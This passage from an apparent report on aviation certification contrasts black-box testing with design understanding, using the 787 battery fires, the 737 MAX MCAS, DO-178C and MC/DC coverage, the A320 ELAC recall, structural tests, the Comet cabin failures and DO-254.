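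The FAA also accepts that a complicated system can fail in simple ways. Its example is a device that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The software may be complex, but the possible failures that matter to the aircraft are false alerts, misleading information and no prediction. An assessor can work out how each would affect a flight without understanding the code. This helps only if the list of failures is complete and the aircraft can survive all of them.

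### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 was expected to be the first airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA knew that phone and electric car makers had run into trouble with such batteries, so in 2007 it added nine special safety requirements. In its assessment, Boeing graded smoke from a battery as hazardous and fire as catastrophic. It estimated that a cell would vent (release gas or fluid under pressure) about once in every 10 million flight hours.

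On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. Cells vented in both batteries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the 787 fleet had then flown less than 52,000 hours, or one event per 26,000 hours, which is nearly 400 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 70,000. Japan's safety board, the JTSB (2014), counted three cases of cell heating in under 250,000 hours, a rate still more than a hundred times the predicted one.

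Boeing's figure came from the battery maker, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar industrial cells in service and had recorded no failures. The amount of data may well have been sufficient. The aircraft battery has eight cells, so by the 3/n rule each industrial cell would have needed only about two years of service without a failure to support the claim. But GS Yuasa's analysis did not compare how the industrial and aircraft cells were used, or in what surroundings. The JTSB concluded that basing the rate on similar batteries was probably inappropriate.

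The more serious error was about what would happen after a cell failed. Boeing knew that a short circuit inside a cell could make it vent, but believed that the damage would stop there and that only overcharging could cause a fire. It based this partly on one test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell and the neighbouring cells got hotter but did not vent. In the Boston aircraft, one cell's overheating set off the other seven. The JTSB noted that the fault tree had left out the spread of heat from cell to cell.

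Boeing and its suppliers arguably tested too little. They relied on a single nail test of a pre-production battery that differed from the final design, and they ran it at normal equipment-bay temperature instead of the highest temperature the battery could face. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB wanted a certification test for internal short circuits. But testers would have had to suspect that heat could spread to know what result to look for, and there had been warnings. A development battery burned at a supplier in 2006, and in 2009 a cell vented in a laboratory, most likely because of an internal short circuit. Boeing had also set the maximum operating temperature at 158°F, the same as for its older nickel-cadmium batteries. Tests after the fire showed that the new battery's cells begin to heat themselves at 144°F.

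So the company had based its tests on a mistaken idea of how the battery fails. In its finding of probable cause, quoted by FlightGlobal, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of an internal short circuit and the FAA for missing this during certification.

Boeing insulated the battery's cells from one another, put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. These changes didn't depend on knowing exactly which flaw had started the short circuits. The FAA let the fleet fly again in April 2013. In terms of the four kinds of design understanding, it had accepted better failure knowledge (what would contain the harm) without a full account of the cause.

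### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automatic nose-down trim in the example above is modelled on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, it did this repeatedly because a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was much too high. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

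Boeing had made MCAS far more powerful during development. The first version acted only at high speed, when both the nose angle and the g-forces were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the nose, could trigger MCAS. If the pilots trimmed back and the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS acted again a few seconds later.

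Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so relying on one sensor was acceptable under that classification. The classification depended on the pilots recognising the movement as runaway trim, pulling back, trimming the other way and, if necessary, switching off the motor.

The NTSB examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested how pilots responded to unwanted trim movements in a simulator, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause them. In the real flights, the same false reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to identify the trim problem among these signals and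 did not react as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had also considered repeated unwanted movements, but judged that pilots would correct each one before the next.

Some people at Boeing had seen evidence against the assumption. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

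The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked to judge independently whether Boeing's certification plans were adequate. Boeing's documents did not present MCAS as one complete function, and the panel found that Boeing had not adequately communicated how the system had changed. In 2020 the US transportation department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

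One simulator session with a failed sensor and all its alerts might well have exposed the problem. More hours of ordinary testing would have been a poor way to find it, because MCAS did what its designers had specified. Bloomfield and Rushby class the crashes as "system failures", which often come from unforeseen interactions between parts that each meet their requirements. A wrong belief about pilots led to a lenient grade, which allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, and the FAA engineers who might have objected didn't have an accurate picture of the design.

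### What the law changed

Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, the FAA required changes to MCAS. MCAS now compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Section 115 of the act also led the FAA to emphasize documenting technical details, failure modes and pilot response times more in its 2024 guidance.

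The new limits on hidden failures go back to 2010, when an advisory group recommended a common standard. The 787 fires also influenced the guidance, which now says that manufacturers using new technology should identify and justify their assumptions, data sources and methods, and leave a larger safety margin where they can't check a critical assumption.

The FAA expects manufacturers to check that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time, though it still doesn't ask for a probability of crew error. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists should review this together, using a simulator or flight test where the situation is complex. They also have to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If the pilots can't do what the analysis assumes, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

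## Aircraft software: requirements, traceability and tests

The safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level, and the developer must then show that the program behaves as assumed in the assessment. Nearly everyone in civil aviation does this by following DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way, but not the only way, of complying with the rules. DO-178C consists mostly of objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements, and companies can propose their own methods of meeting these objectives.

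### One requirement, from the aircraft down to the test

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown, destroy the wing's lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If they all rose in flight, the aircraft could crash, so the software that commands them would be level A. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one requirement goes through these steps:

| Step | Content |
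|---|---|
| System requirement | The spoilers extend on landing and never in flight. |
| High-level software requirement | The software commands the spoilers to extend when the aircraft is on the ground and either the wheels are spinning or the height is below 10 feet. |
| Low-level software requirement | Every 20 milliseconds, set the "extend" command to true if the ground signal is true and either wheel speed is above 70 knots or radio height is below 10 feet. Otherwise set it to false. |
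| Source code | A few lines that read the three signals, compare them with the limits and set the command. |
| Test | With the ground signal true, wheel speed zero and height 5 feet, the computer must command the spoilers to extend. |

Each step settles something the step above left open. The high-level requirement defines a landing in terms the software can detect. The low-level requirement is detailed enough that a programmer can write the code without guessing.

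The developer also records the links between the steps, which engineers call traces. A reviewer can follow them down from each requirement to check that it is implemented in the code and has at least one test, or up from a line of code to find out why the line is there. The traces are the part of the certification file that contains traceable function, the knowledge of what each part of a design is for.

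Some software requirements don't trace to any system requirement. If the height sensor is noisy, for example, the programmers might decide to average its last five readings. Under DO-178C, this is a derived requirement, and the developer must send it to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. They may notice that averaging can delay the spoilers by up to a tenth of a second, and they know whether that matters on a short runway.

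Testers write tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs, such as a height sensor that sends no data. They test the compiled program as well as reviewing the source code, because compilers can introduce errors and developers rarely put compilers through onerous qualification. Some tests have to run on the same kind of computer that the aircraft will use.

### Counting the objectives

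DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software. Rushby and colleagues put the number at 69 for level B, 62 for C and 26 for D, and level E has none. Sorting them by subject gives this count:

| Level | All objectives | Running tests | Checking that the tests were good enough | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| C | 62 | 5 | 6 | 51 |
| B | 69 | 5 | 7 | 57 |
| A | 71 | 5 | 9 | 57 |

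Of the 57 other objectives at level A, 29 cover reviews and analyses of the requirements, design and code. 7 cover producing the requirements, design and code, 7 cover planning, 6 configuration management, 5 quality assurance and 3 dealings with the authority. These counts are only a rough guide to effort, since one testing objective can require thousands of tests. But a developer with only test results would have no evidence for most of the objectives.

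Configuration management requires the developer to label every version of every item, control changes, and be able to retrieve an old version and rebuild it exactly. Without this, nobody could be sure that the program on the aircraft was the one that was tested.

People who sell certification services also describe DO-178 as the opposite of black-box testing. In Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (2021), Vance Hilderman of the consultancy AFuzion said that armed forces used to test their avionics very well from the outside without really knowing what was inside, but now use DO-178 almost everywhere.

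### What each level adds

DO-178C rarely explains why meeting its objectives should make software safe. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the missing reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system has a required property.

At level D the main argument has two premises: the high-level requirements correctly carry out the system requirements, and the compiled program satisfies the high-level requirements. Supporting arguments about planning, configuration management and quality assurance give reasons to trust the evidence. No objective at this level concerns low-level requirements or source code review, so a company can get level D software approved without anyone outside the programming team having read the code. This is the closest DO-178C comes to black-box testing. But level D is for software whose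 failure would have minor effects, and safety assessors need to know the aircraft to judge whether the effects would be minor.

Level C, for major failures, adds 36 objectives, the largest increase of any level. The developer must write low-level requirements, check them against the high-level ones, review the source code against them, and test the program against both. The tests must run every statement in the code at least once.

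Level B adds seven objectives. Six are to check that the requirements, design and code suit the computer the software will run on and can be verified, and the seventh is to test more thoroughly. About a dozen of the checks now require independence, which means someone other than the author must do them. Level A requires independence for more checks but adds only two objectives, both for checking the tests. One is the coverage rule described below, and the other deals with machine code that the compiler adds without any corresponding source code.

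Access to the program's internals therefore becomes indispensable at level C, by the removal test. Under DO-178C, an authority could not accept software that might cause a major or more severe failure if the developer withheld the code and its detailed requirements.

Holloway and Graydon point out that the argument's conclusion is about safety, but its premises are only about correctness. Correct software can be dangerous if its requirements are wrong. The conclusion follows only if a separate safety process has already put everything necessary for safety into the requirements and assigned the right level. They also found that for most groups of objectives, neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why the group is sufficient. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they disagreed about why, and even more about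 which level each objective belonged to.

### Four tests instead of eight

The coverage rule for level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). In the spoiler example, the decision is the whole expression "on ground AND (wheels spinning OR height below 10 feet)", and it contains three conditions, each true or false. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. With three conditions there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

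| Test | On ground | Wheels spinning | Below 10 feet | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the ground signal but have different outcomes, so the ground signal affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the height. Some of these combinations could occur only if a sensor had failed, which is a good reason to test them.

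The lower levels require less. Level C requires every statement to run, and test 1 alone may do that. Level B requires every decision to come out both true and false, and tests 1 and 2 do that. Suppose the programmer typed the wrong sign, so the code checks whether the height is above 10 feet. Tests 1 and 2 would still pass, because the height makes no difference in either, but tests 3 and 4 would fail.

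A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ to cover every combination, so ten conditions need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024. According to Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, the MC/DC requirement was a compromise, because the committee for the previous edition, DO-178B, wanted developers of level A software to explore all the logic but knew that this was impractical. The committee borrowed an approach from hardware logic testing that three aircraft programmes had already tried on software.

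The compromise can miss mistakes. If the programmer had used an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two conditions is true, all four tests would pass, but the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing, with the wheels spinning and the height below 10 feet. Testers working from the requirements would almost certainly try such a landing and find the mistake. MC/DC measures how thoroughly requirements-based tests have exercised the code, and Holloway sharply criticizes people who treat it as a kind of testing in its own right.

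### Three purposes of the rule

Engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby argues that this combination lets MC/DC serve three purposes, the most obvious of which is thorough testing.

It also forces developers to write detailed requirements. If the code has a branch for wheel speeds above 70 knots and the requirements never mention wheel speed, testers working from the requirements have no reason to write a test for that branch. The tests can reach full coverage only if the requirements distinguish nearly as many cases as the code does.

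The remaining purpose is to expose code that no requirement explains. Suppose a programmer left in a shortcut that extends the spoilers whenever a maintenance input holds one particular 32-bit value. Random testing would hit that value about once in four billion tries. An engineer measuring coverage would immediately see that no test had entered the branch. The team would then have to add a missing test, correct the requirements, delete the code, or show that it cannot run on this aircraft. Rushby adds that supposedly unreachable code is worth removing because experience shows that it sometimes runs.

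He warns that a substitute may not serve all three purposes. A company might propose a method that tests the code just as thoroughly, and an authority might accept it without noticing that it doesn't check the detail of the requirements or find unexplained code. Black-box testing is such a substitute, since nobody can measure coverage without the code.

### Whether this amounts to understanding

Engineers who can follow these traces understand the program in a useful sense. When a test fails, they can trace the wrong output to the code that produced it and the requirement behind that code, and decide which is at fault. They can also tell what a proposed change will affect. They have already looked for functions that no requirement calls for, which testers who see only inputs and outputs can find only by luck.

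A trace from a line of code to a requirement records only that somebody linked the two. The code may still be wrong, and the person may have made the link only to complete the paperwork. Holloway and Graydon note that DO-178C assumes its documents are complete and unambiguous but doesn't consistently require anyone to show it. In particular, no objective directly requires a developer to show that the software requirements are complete. They think differences in how strictly assessors check the documents may explain why some companies report needing much more work to get approval than others. Rushby worried in 2011 that companies were sending more software work to contractors with no tradition of safety engineering, and that the outside consultants who checked this work might lack unwritten knowledge of the system.

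Completeness matters because the dangerous mistakes seem to be in the requirements. Rushby concluded from incident reports, supported by anecdotal evidence, that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. He suspected that the weak point was the step from system requirements to high-level software requirements. His conclusion suggests that DO-178's checks on code work. But engineers can have a full set of traces and complete coverage and still miss a situation that neither the requirements nor the code addresses.

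A 1993 accident in Warsaw involved logic much like the spoiler example. A Lufthansa A320 touched down lightly on a wet runway, and its computers held back the spoilers and reverse thrust for about nine seconds because the aircraft didn't yet meet the specified conditions for being on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but also cited the design of the braking logic, which the software had implemented as its requirements specified.

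### Possible perfection

Rushby connects DO-178C's evidence of correctness with aviation's target failure rates by considering the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is a stronger property than meeting the written requirements, because those may be wrong. Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood had introduced the idea of possible perfection more than a decade earlier. The probability of perfection works much like P, the probability of fault-free software in the earlier formula for surviving n demands, and each additional check raises it.

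A perfect program never fails, so only an imperfect one contributes to the risk:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Industries focus on different factors. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require enough random tests to show that the second, the chance that imperfect software fails, is below about 1 in 1,000. If they accepted that modest checking of the design left only a 1 in 10 chance of imperfection, testing would need to show only that the second factor is below about 1 in 100. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 300 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

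Aviation instead assumes that an imperfect program will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, and relies entirely on making imperfection unlikely. Taken literally, this would require level A checking to leave at most about a one in a billion chance of a dangerous flaw.

Rushby doesn't believe it achieves that. Aircraft software had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, and the programs concerned had flown far less than a billion hours. He put the real failure rate at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, though they take no credit for this under DO-178. He thought this testing could plausibly keep the second factor below 10⁻³. Dividing the failure rate by that factor gives a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴, or one dangerous flaw in every 10,000 level A programs. He makes clear that these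 are rough guesses, and he skips some difficult steps in the mathematics. They still suggest that testing and examination of the design both contribute to the result, and that neither would be enough alone.

The argument also implies a limit on what checking the code can achieve. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety assessors left out a dangerous situation, the probability of imperfection is at least 1 in 1,000, however carefully programmers and reviewers work afterwards.

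One way to reduce the risk from software failures is to add a monitor, a small separate program that checks a few safety rules while the main software runs. If the main software breaks a rule, the monitor raises an alarm and other systems ignore the main software's output. A monitor for the spoilers might only check that they never receive a command to extend above a certain height. Because the monitor is so simple, assessors can be much more confident that it is perfect. Rushby reports that assessors can multiply the main program's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, although multiplying the failure rates of two programs is not generally valid. If the main program fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the combined rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. However, a monitor can also raise false alarms and shut down software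 that was working.

### The safety record as evidence

In 2011 Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. Holloway made nearly the same statement the following year and called the evidence for the standard's success quite strong. Both wrote before the 737 MAX crashes, in which the software, as at Warsaw, did what its designers had specified. These accidents count against the record only if a wrong requirement is a software error. The distinction matters for judging DO-178C because the standard takes the system requirements as given.

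A few years later Holloway was more cautious. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper he wrote with Graydon that grew out of a 2014 workshop, found little compelling evidence on whether standards for safety-critical software work. Having careful developers may explain both good software and compliance with a standard. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. Nobody had properly measured the correlation between compliance and good software, which would be hard because serious failures are rare, the standards have changed over the years, and assessors apply them differently.

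Engineers disagree about how much individual techniques such as MC/DC achieve, and there is little public data to settle the question. Companies have records of which checks found which faults, but they are reluctant to release them, partly because competitors or claimants' lawyers might use them. An experiment would need professional programmers willing to give up a great deal of time.

Rushby lists other possible causes of the good record. Investigators study every accident and pass on the lessons, airliner designs change only gradually, and a small number of experienced companies do most of the work. The record is therefore good evidence for the whole system that includes DO-178C, but much weaker evidence for any single DO-178C objective. It doesn't support dropping the examination of the design while keeping the tests, because nobody has flown airliners that way for long enough to learn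 whether it is safe.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published preliminary data from the US authorities in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. According to these data, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as control switched between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

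Four weeks later, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not vulnerable, nor was any version on the newer ELAC E. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive. It required affected aircraft to return to the previous version, L103+, before their next flight after 29 November, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*).

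EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue event. In the worst case, according to the directive, the computer could move the elevator without a command and load the aircraft beyond what its structure can bear. Such a failure would be catastrophic, and the software had passed certification and was already in service.

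The hazard was well known. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single energetic particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1. Designers usually protect against this with several channels that check one another, and often with software as well. Daniels, who co-wrote DO-178C, worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380. His team identified the critical data and stored three copies of each item so the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. EASA had required this protection even though the system already had redundant channels.

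Certification therefore missed that a change to the software had left a known hazard without enough protection on one type of hardware. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels didn't cross-check and that the software lacked safeguards such as triple copies, but he calls this a guess. Airbus' labels connect L104 with a programme named "Safety Beyond Standard", so the update was apparently meant to make the aircraft safer. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) found it astonishing that the designers had got the system right and then got it wrong when they developed it further. He also relayed that Thales, which makes the computer, had told Reuters it was not responsible for the software behind the function.

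Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the flaw, even with full MC/DC, because testers normally run the program with its memory intact. To find it, engineers would have to flip bits deliberately or work out which data would be dangerous if corrupted, and both require having the hazard in mind. It isn't publicly known whether the requirements for L104 left out protection against such corruption or the design failed to provide it. The NTSB's investigation was still open in May 2026.

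The diagnosis also depended on knowing the design. Airbus found the vulnerability by examining the architecture of the flight controls. It could not have used statistics to trace a single five-second event in a fleet of thousands to one software version on one type of computer. Configuration records then showed which aircraft had L104, and Airbus still had an approved earlier version to reinstall. It estimated that the work would take three hours per aircraft.

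## Where aviation relies on physical tests and accepts parts it cannot see into

Wings and engines support the view that testing alone is enough for certification better than software does. Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer usually bends a complete airframe with hydraulic jacks. Engine makers fire dead birds into a running engine and use an explosive charge to release a fan blade at full speed. In a 2025 case study for Microsoft, Paul Alp calls testing "a centerpiece of compliance" in aircraft design. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing advanced AI on the model of the FAA's type certificate, describes such licensing as approval based on experiments that demonstrate a product's safety.

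Alp also lists analysis, past findings of compliance, inspection and system architecture as other ways to comply. He adds that some design features need no test.

### Three tests and how to pass them

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Static load | Apply the limit load, the largest expected in service, and then the ultimate load, 1.5 times as large | No harmful permanent bending at limit load, and no failure for three seconds at ultimate load |
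| Large bird | Fire one bird of 1.85 to 3.65 kg, depending on the size of the inlet, into an engine at take-off power | No hazardous result, such as an uncontrolled fire or debris bursting through the casing, with the throttle untouched for 15 seconds |
| Blade release | Break off the most critical blade at the highest permitted speed | The engine contains the damage, does not catch fire and stays on its mountings for at least 15 seconds, unless the damage shuts it down |

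The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) explains how manufacturers can meet the strength criteria. The bird-ingestion rule for engines is section 33.76 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, and LegalFix's *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests* reproduces section 33.94 on blade release. An engine can pass either test even if it is damaged beyond repair.

Section 25.631, the rule for bird strikes on the tail, relies less on testing. The aircraft must be able to land safely after its tail hits an eight-pound bird at design cruising speed. A manufacturer can comply by duplicating the structure and putting the controls where a bird can't reach them, or by using data from similar aircraft.

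### How one wing can stand for a fleet

Manufacturers typically break only one airframe in testing. If engineers knew nothing about the design, the formula for failure-free trials would let them conclude from one wing passing the test, with 95% confidence, only that no more than 95% of such wings would fail it. The test is much stronger evidence because engineers already know how the tested wing relates to the other wings and to the loads they will meet.

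Engineers use a model of how the aircraft flies to calculate the loads for many combinations of speed, weight, gust and manoeuvre, and look for the worst ones. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* requires them to check their methods against loads measured in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. Ultimate load often permanently bends the structure, so engineers can't test every case on one specimen. The FAA lets manufacturers combine several cases in one test, each the worst for a different part of the structure.

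The engine tests also depend on picking the worst case. FAA guidance (1990) defines the critical blade as the one that is hardest to contain. For the turbine, the rule as published on RisingUp requires the engine maker to consider the weight of each blade and the strength of the casing beside it, at the casing's temperature and pressure at full speed. A tester who knew nothing about the inside of the engine would have to release every blade in turn, losing an engine each time.

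An engine maker can skip the large-bird test by showing that the blade-release test is harder on the casing and unbalances the rotor more. To show this, the maker has to know what each event does to the engine.

Applying the result to the rest of the fleet requires knowledge of materials and production. The manufacturer knows which alloy it used and how much its strength varies, and the authority checks that the factory keeps building to the same drawings. Metal varies from batch to batch, so the specimen may be slightly stronger than the average wing. If the manufacturer relies on tests alone for a part with no alternative path for the flight loads, it must allow for this variation. For metals, it can do this by multiplying the test loads by 1.15, which raises the ultimate load from 1.5 to about 1.73 times the limit load.

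### When analysis may replace the test

Section 25.307, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proof of structure*, requires manufacturers to test an aircraft structure unless experience has shown that structural analysis is reliable for that kind of structure. The FAA says the rule's basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s.

In practice most of the evidence is analysis, because proving every critical load by test alone is usually impractical. The FAA sorts structures into three classes according to how closely they resemble something already tested:

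| Structure | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| New: the design or material differs significantly from earlier ones | Analysis, with new tests up to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new: comparable to a tested design | Analysis checked against the old tests, with some further testing |
| Derivative: nearly identical to a tested design | Analysis supported by the old tests, often with no new ones |

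If a manufacturer makes a heavier version of an airliner, for example, and thickens some parts to carry the extra weight without changing the layout or materials, the test of the earlier version may be enough. Certification by analysis has grown this way, with each full-scale test making the computer model more credible and the manufacturer then using the model for the next version. For complex modern structures, the FAA trusts such models only after full-scale tests have confirmed them.

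The test therefore checks the engineers' predictions as well as the wing. If the measurements disagree with the analysis, the FAA expects the manufacturer to find out why, even if nothing broke. If the structure breaks below ultimate load, the amount of retesting depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure. In February 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 test airframe broke at 1.45 times limit load, about 3% below the ultimate load it was required to withstand. Airbus reinforced the wing, and EASA certified the aircraft that December without a second full-scale test to destruction.

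The FAA accepts strength tests alone when no reliable analysis of a part exists. The certification file then doesn't have to explain how the part carries its load, but the manufacturer still has to know what the part is made of and which loads are critical.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what can happen when a manufacturer relies on a test without understanding how the test affects the specimen. The Comet cruised at twice the height of other airliners, so its cabin had to hold about 50% more pressure than usual. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland knew the design was new territory and tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure. The company and its regulator believed a cabin that survived this would not later fail from metal fatigue, the gradual cracking caused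 by repeated loads.

By 1953 engineers had begun to doubt that belief. De Havilland pressurised the front section from its earlier tests about 16,000 more times. A crack eventually started at a window corner, but the company wanted the aircraft to last only 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people. The airline grounded its fleet, and a committee had changes made for every cause it could imagine. It considered fatigue in the wings, but de Havilland's designers still thought the pressure test had removed any doubt about the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

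Investigators then put a complete Comet that had been in airline service into a water tank and repeatedly pumped up its cabin. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the court of inquiry, gives these figures:

| Cabin | Pressurised flights or test cycles before it failed |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | About 18,000 |
| Comet in the water tank | 3,060, of which 1,230 were real flights |
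| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

The wreckage from Elba showed fatigue at the corner of a window in the cabin roof. Salvage crews recovered little from the aircraft lost near Naples, but the same explanation appeared to fit.

Nominally identical structures always differ somewhat in fatigue life. The court's advisers expected a spread of at least 9 to 1 at such high stress, and the lives of the three complete aircraft were well within that range. De Havilland's section lasted 20 times as long as the Naples aircraft, and the court attributed at least part of that difference to the earlier overpressure.

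At twice the working pressure, the metal at the window corners had stretched permanently, while most of the skin around it had stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. Each ordinary pressure cycle after that put less tension on the corners, where cracks would otherwise have started. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives more weight to cold-working, a change in the metal itself. On either explanation, the strength test had made the specimen more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service, none of which had been through it.

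De Havilland also didn't know how high the stress was. It had calculated an average of about 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches near the window corners, and preferred to rely on tests rather than attempt a finer calculation. Measurements on the tank aircraft implied about 43,000 at the edge. The company at first found this hard to believe, because its own test section had survived double pressure, at which the stress would have been 86,000, and the metal breaks at about 65,000. The section survived because permanent stretching had kept the stress from rising that far.

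De Havilland missed the Comet's weakness partly because it ran the wrong test. The tank test exposed the weakness within weeks, and from 1956 British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. But engineers needed to know how metal responds to overload to see why the specimen's history mattered. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that overpressure might lengthen the specimen's life, but he thought 16,000 cycles left ample margin. The court considered this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time.

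A single correct test would not have established the safe life either. If the aircraft tested in the tank had been one of the strongest, a spread of 9 to 1 in lifetimes would mean that the weakest might last only 340 flights. The court therefore recommended lower stresses, wider use of calculation, and strain gauges to check the calculations. Under modern rules on damage tolerance, manufacturers have to assume that cracks will occur and show that the structure can carry its loads until an inspection finds them.

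### Simple and complex electronics

An electronic chip can fail without visible warning, and a chip that handles one input correctly may mishandle the next. The aviation standard for electronic hardware, DO-254, deals with this by dividing devices into simple and complex. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (AC 20-152A, 2022) explains how to apply the standard to the three most critical design assurance levels, A to C. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* makes the same division in Europe.

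A chip designed for the aircraft counts as simple only if tests and analyses together can show that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. Eight tests cover everything that a chip with three on-off inputs and no memory can do. With 32 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, which a machine running a million tests a second would get through in 72 minutes. With 64 inputs, the same machine would need about 585,000 years.

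Memory makes the problem worse because the output then also depends on past inputs, and a tester can't be sure from the outside that a chip has no memory. The FAA therefore bases the classification on what the design contains, including the number of functions, clocks and internal states. It also warns that a device built entirely from simple items may be complex.

Even where exhaustive testing is possible, somebody must first look inside the chip to establish that the tests are exhaustive. The manufacturer can then leave out much of the design paperwork, but it still has to define the chip's functions, verify all of them, and control the chip's configuration so that the factory can reproduce it. For a complex chip, however, the manufacturer has to follow the full DO-254 process. At levels A and B, this includes tracing the detailed design to the requirements, much as DO-178C requires for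 software.

### Processors bought off the shelf

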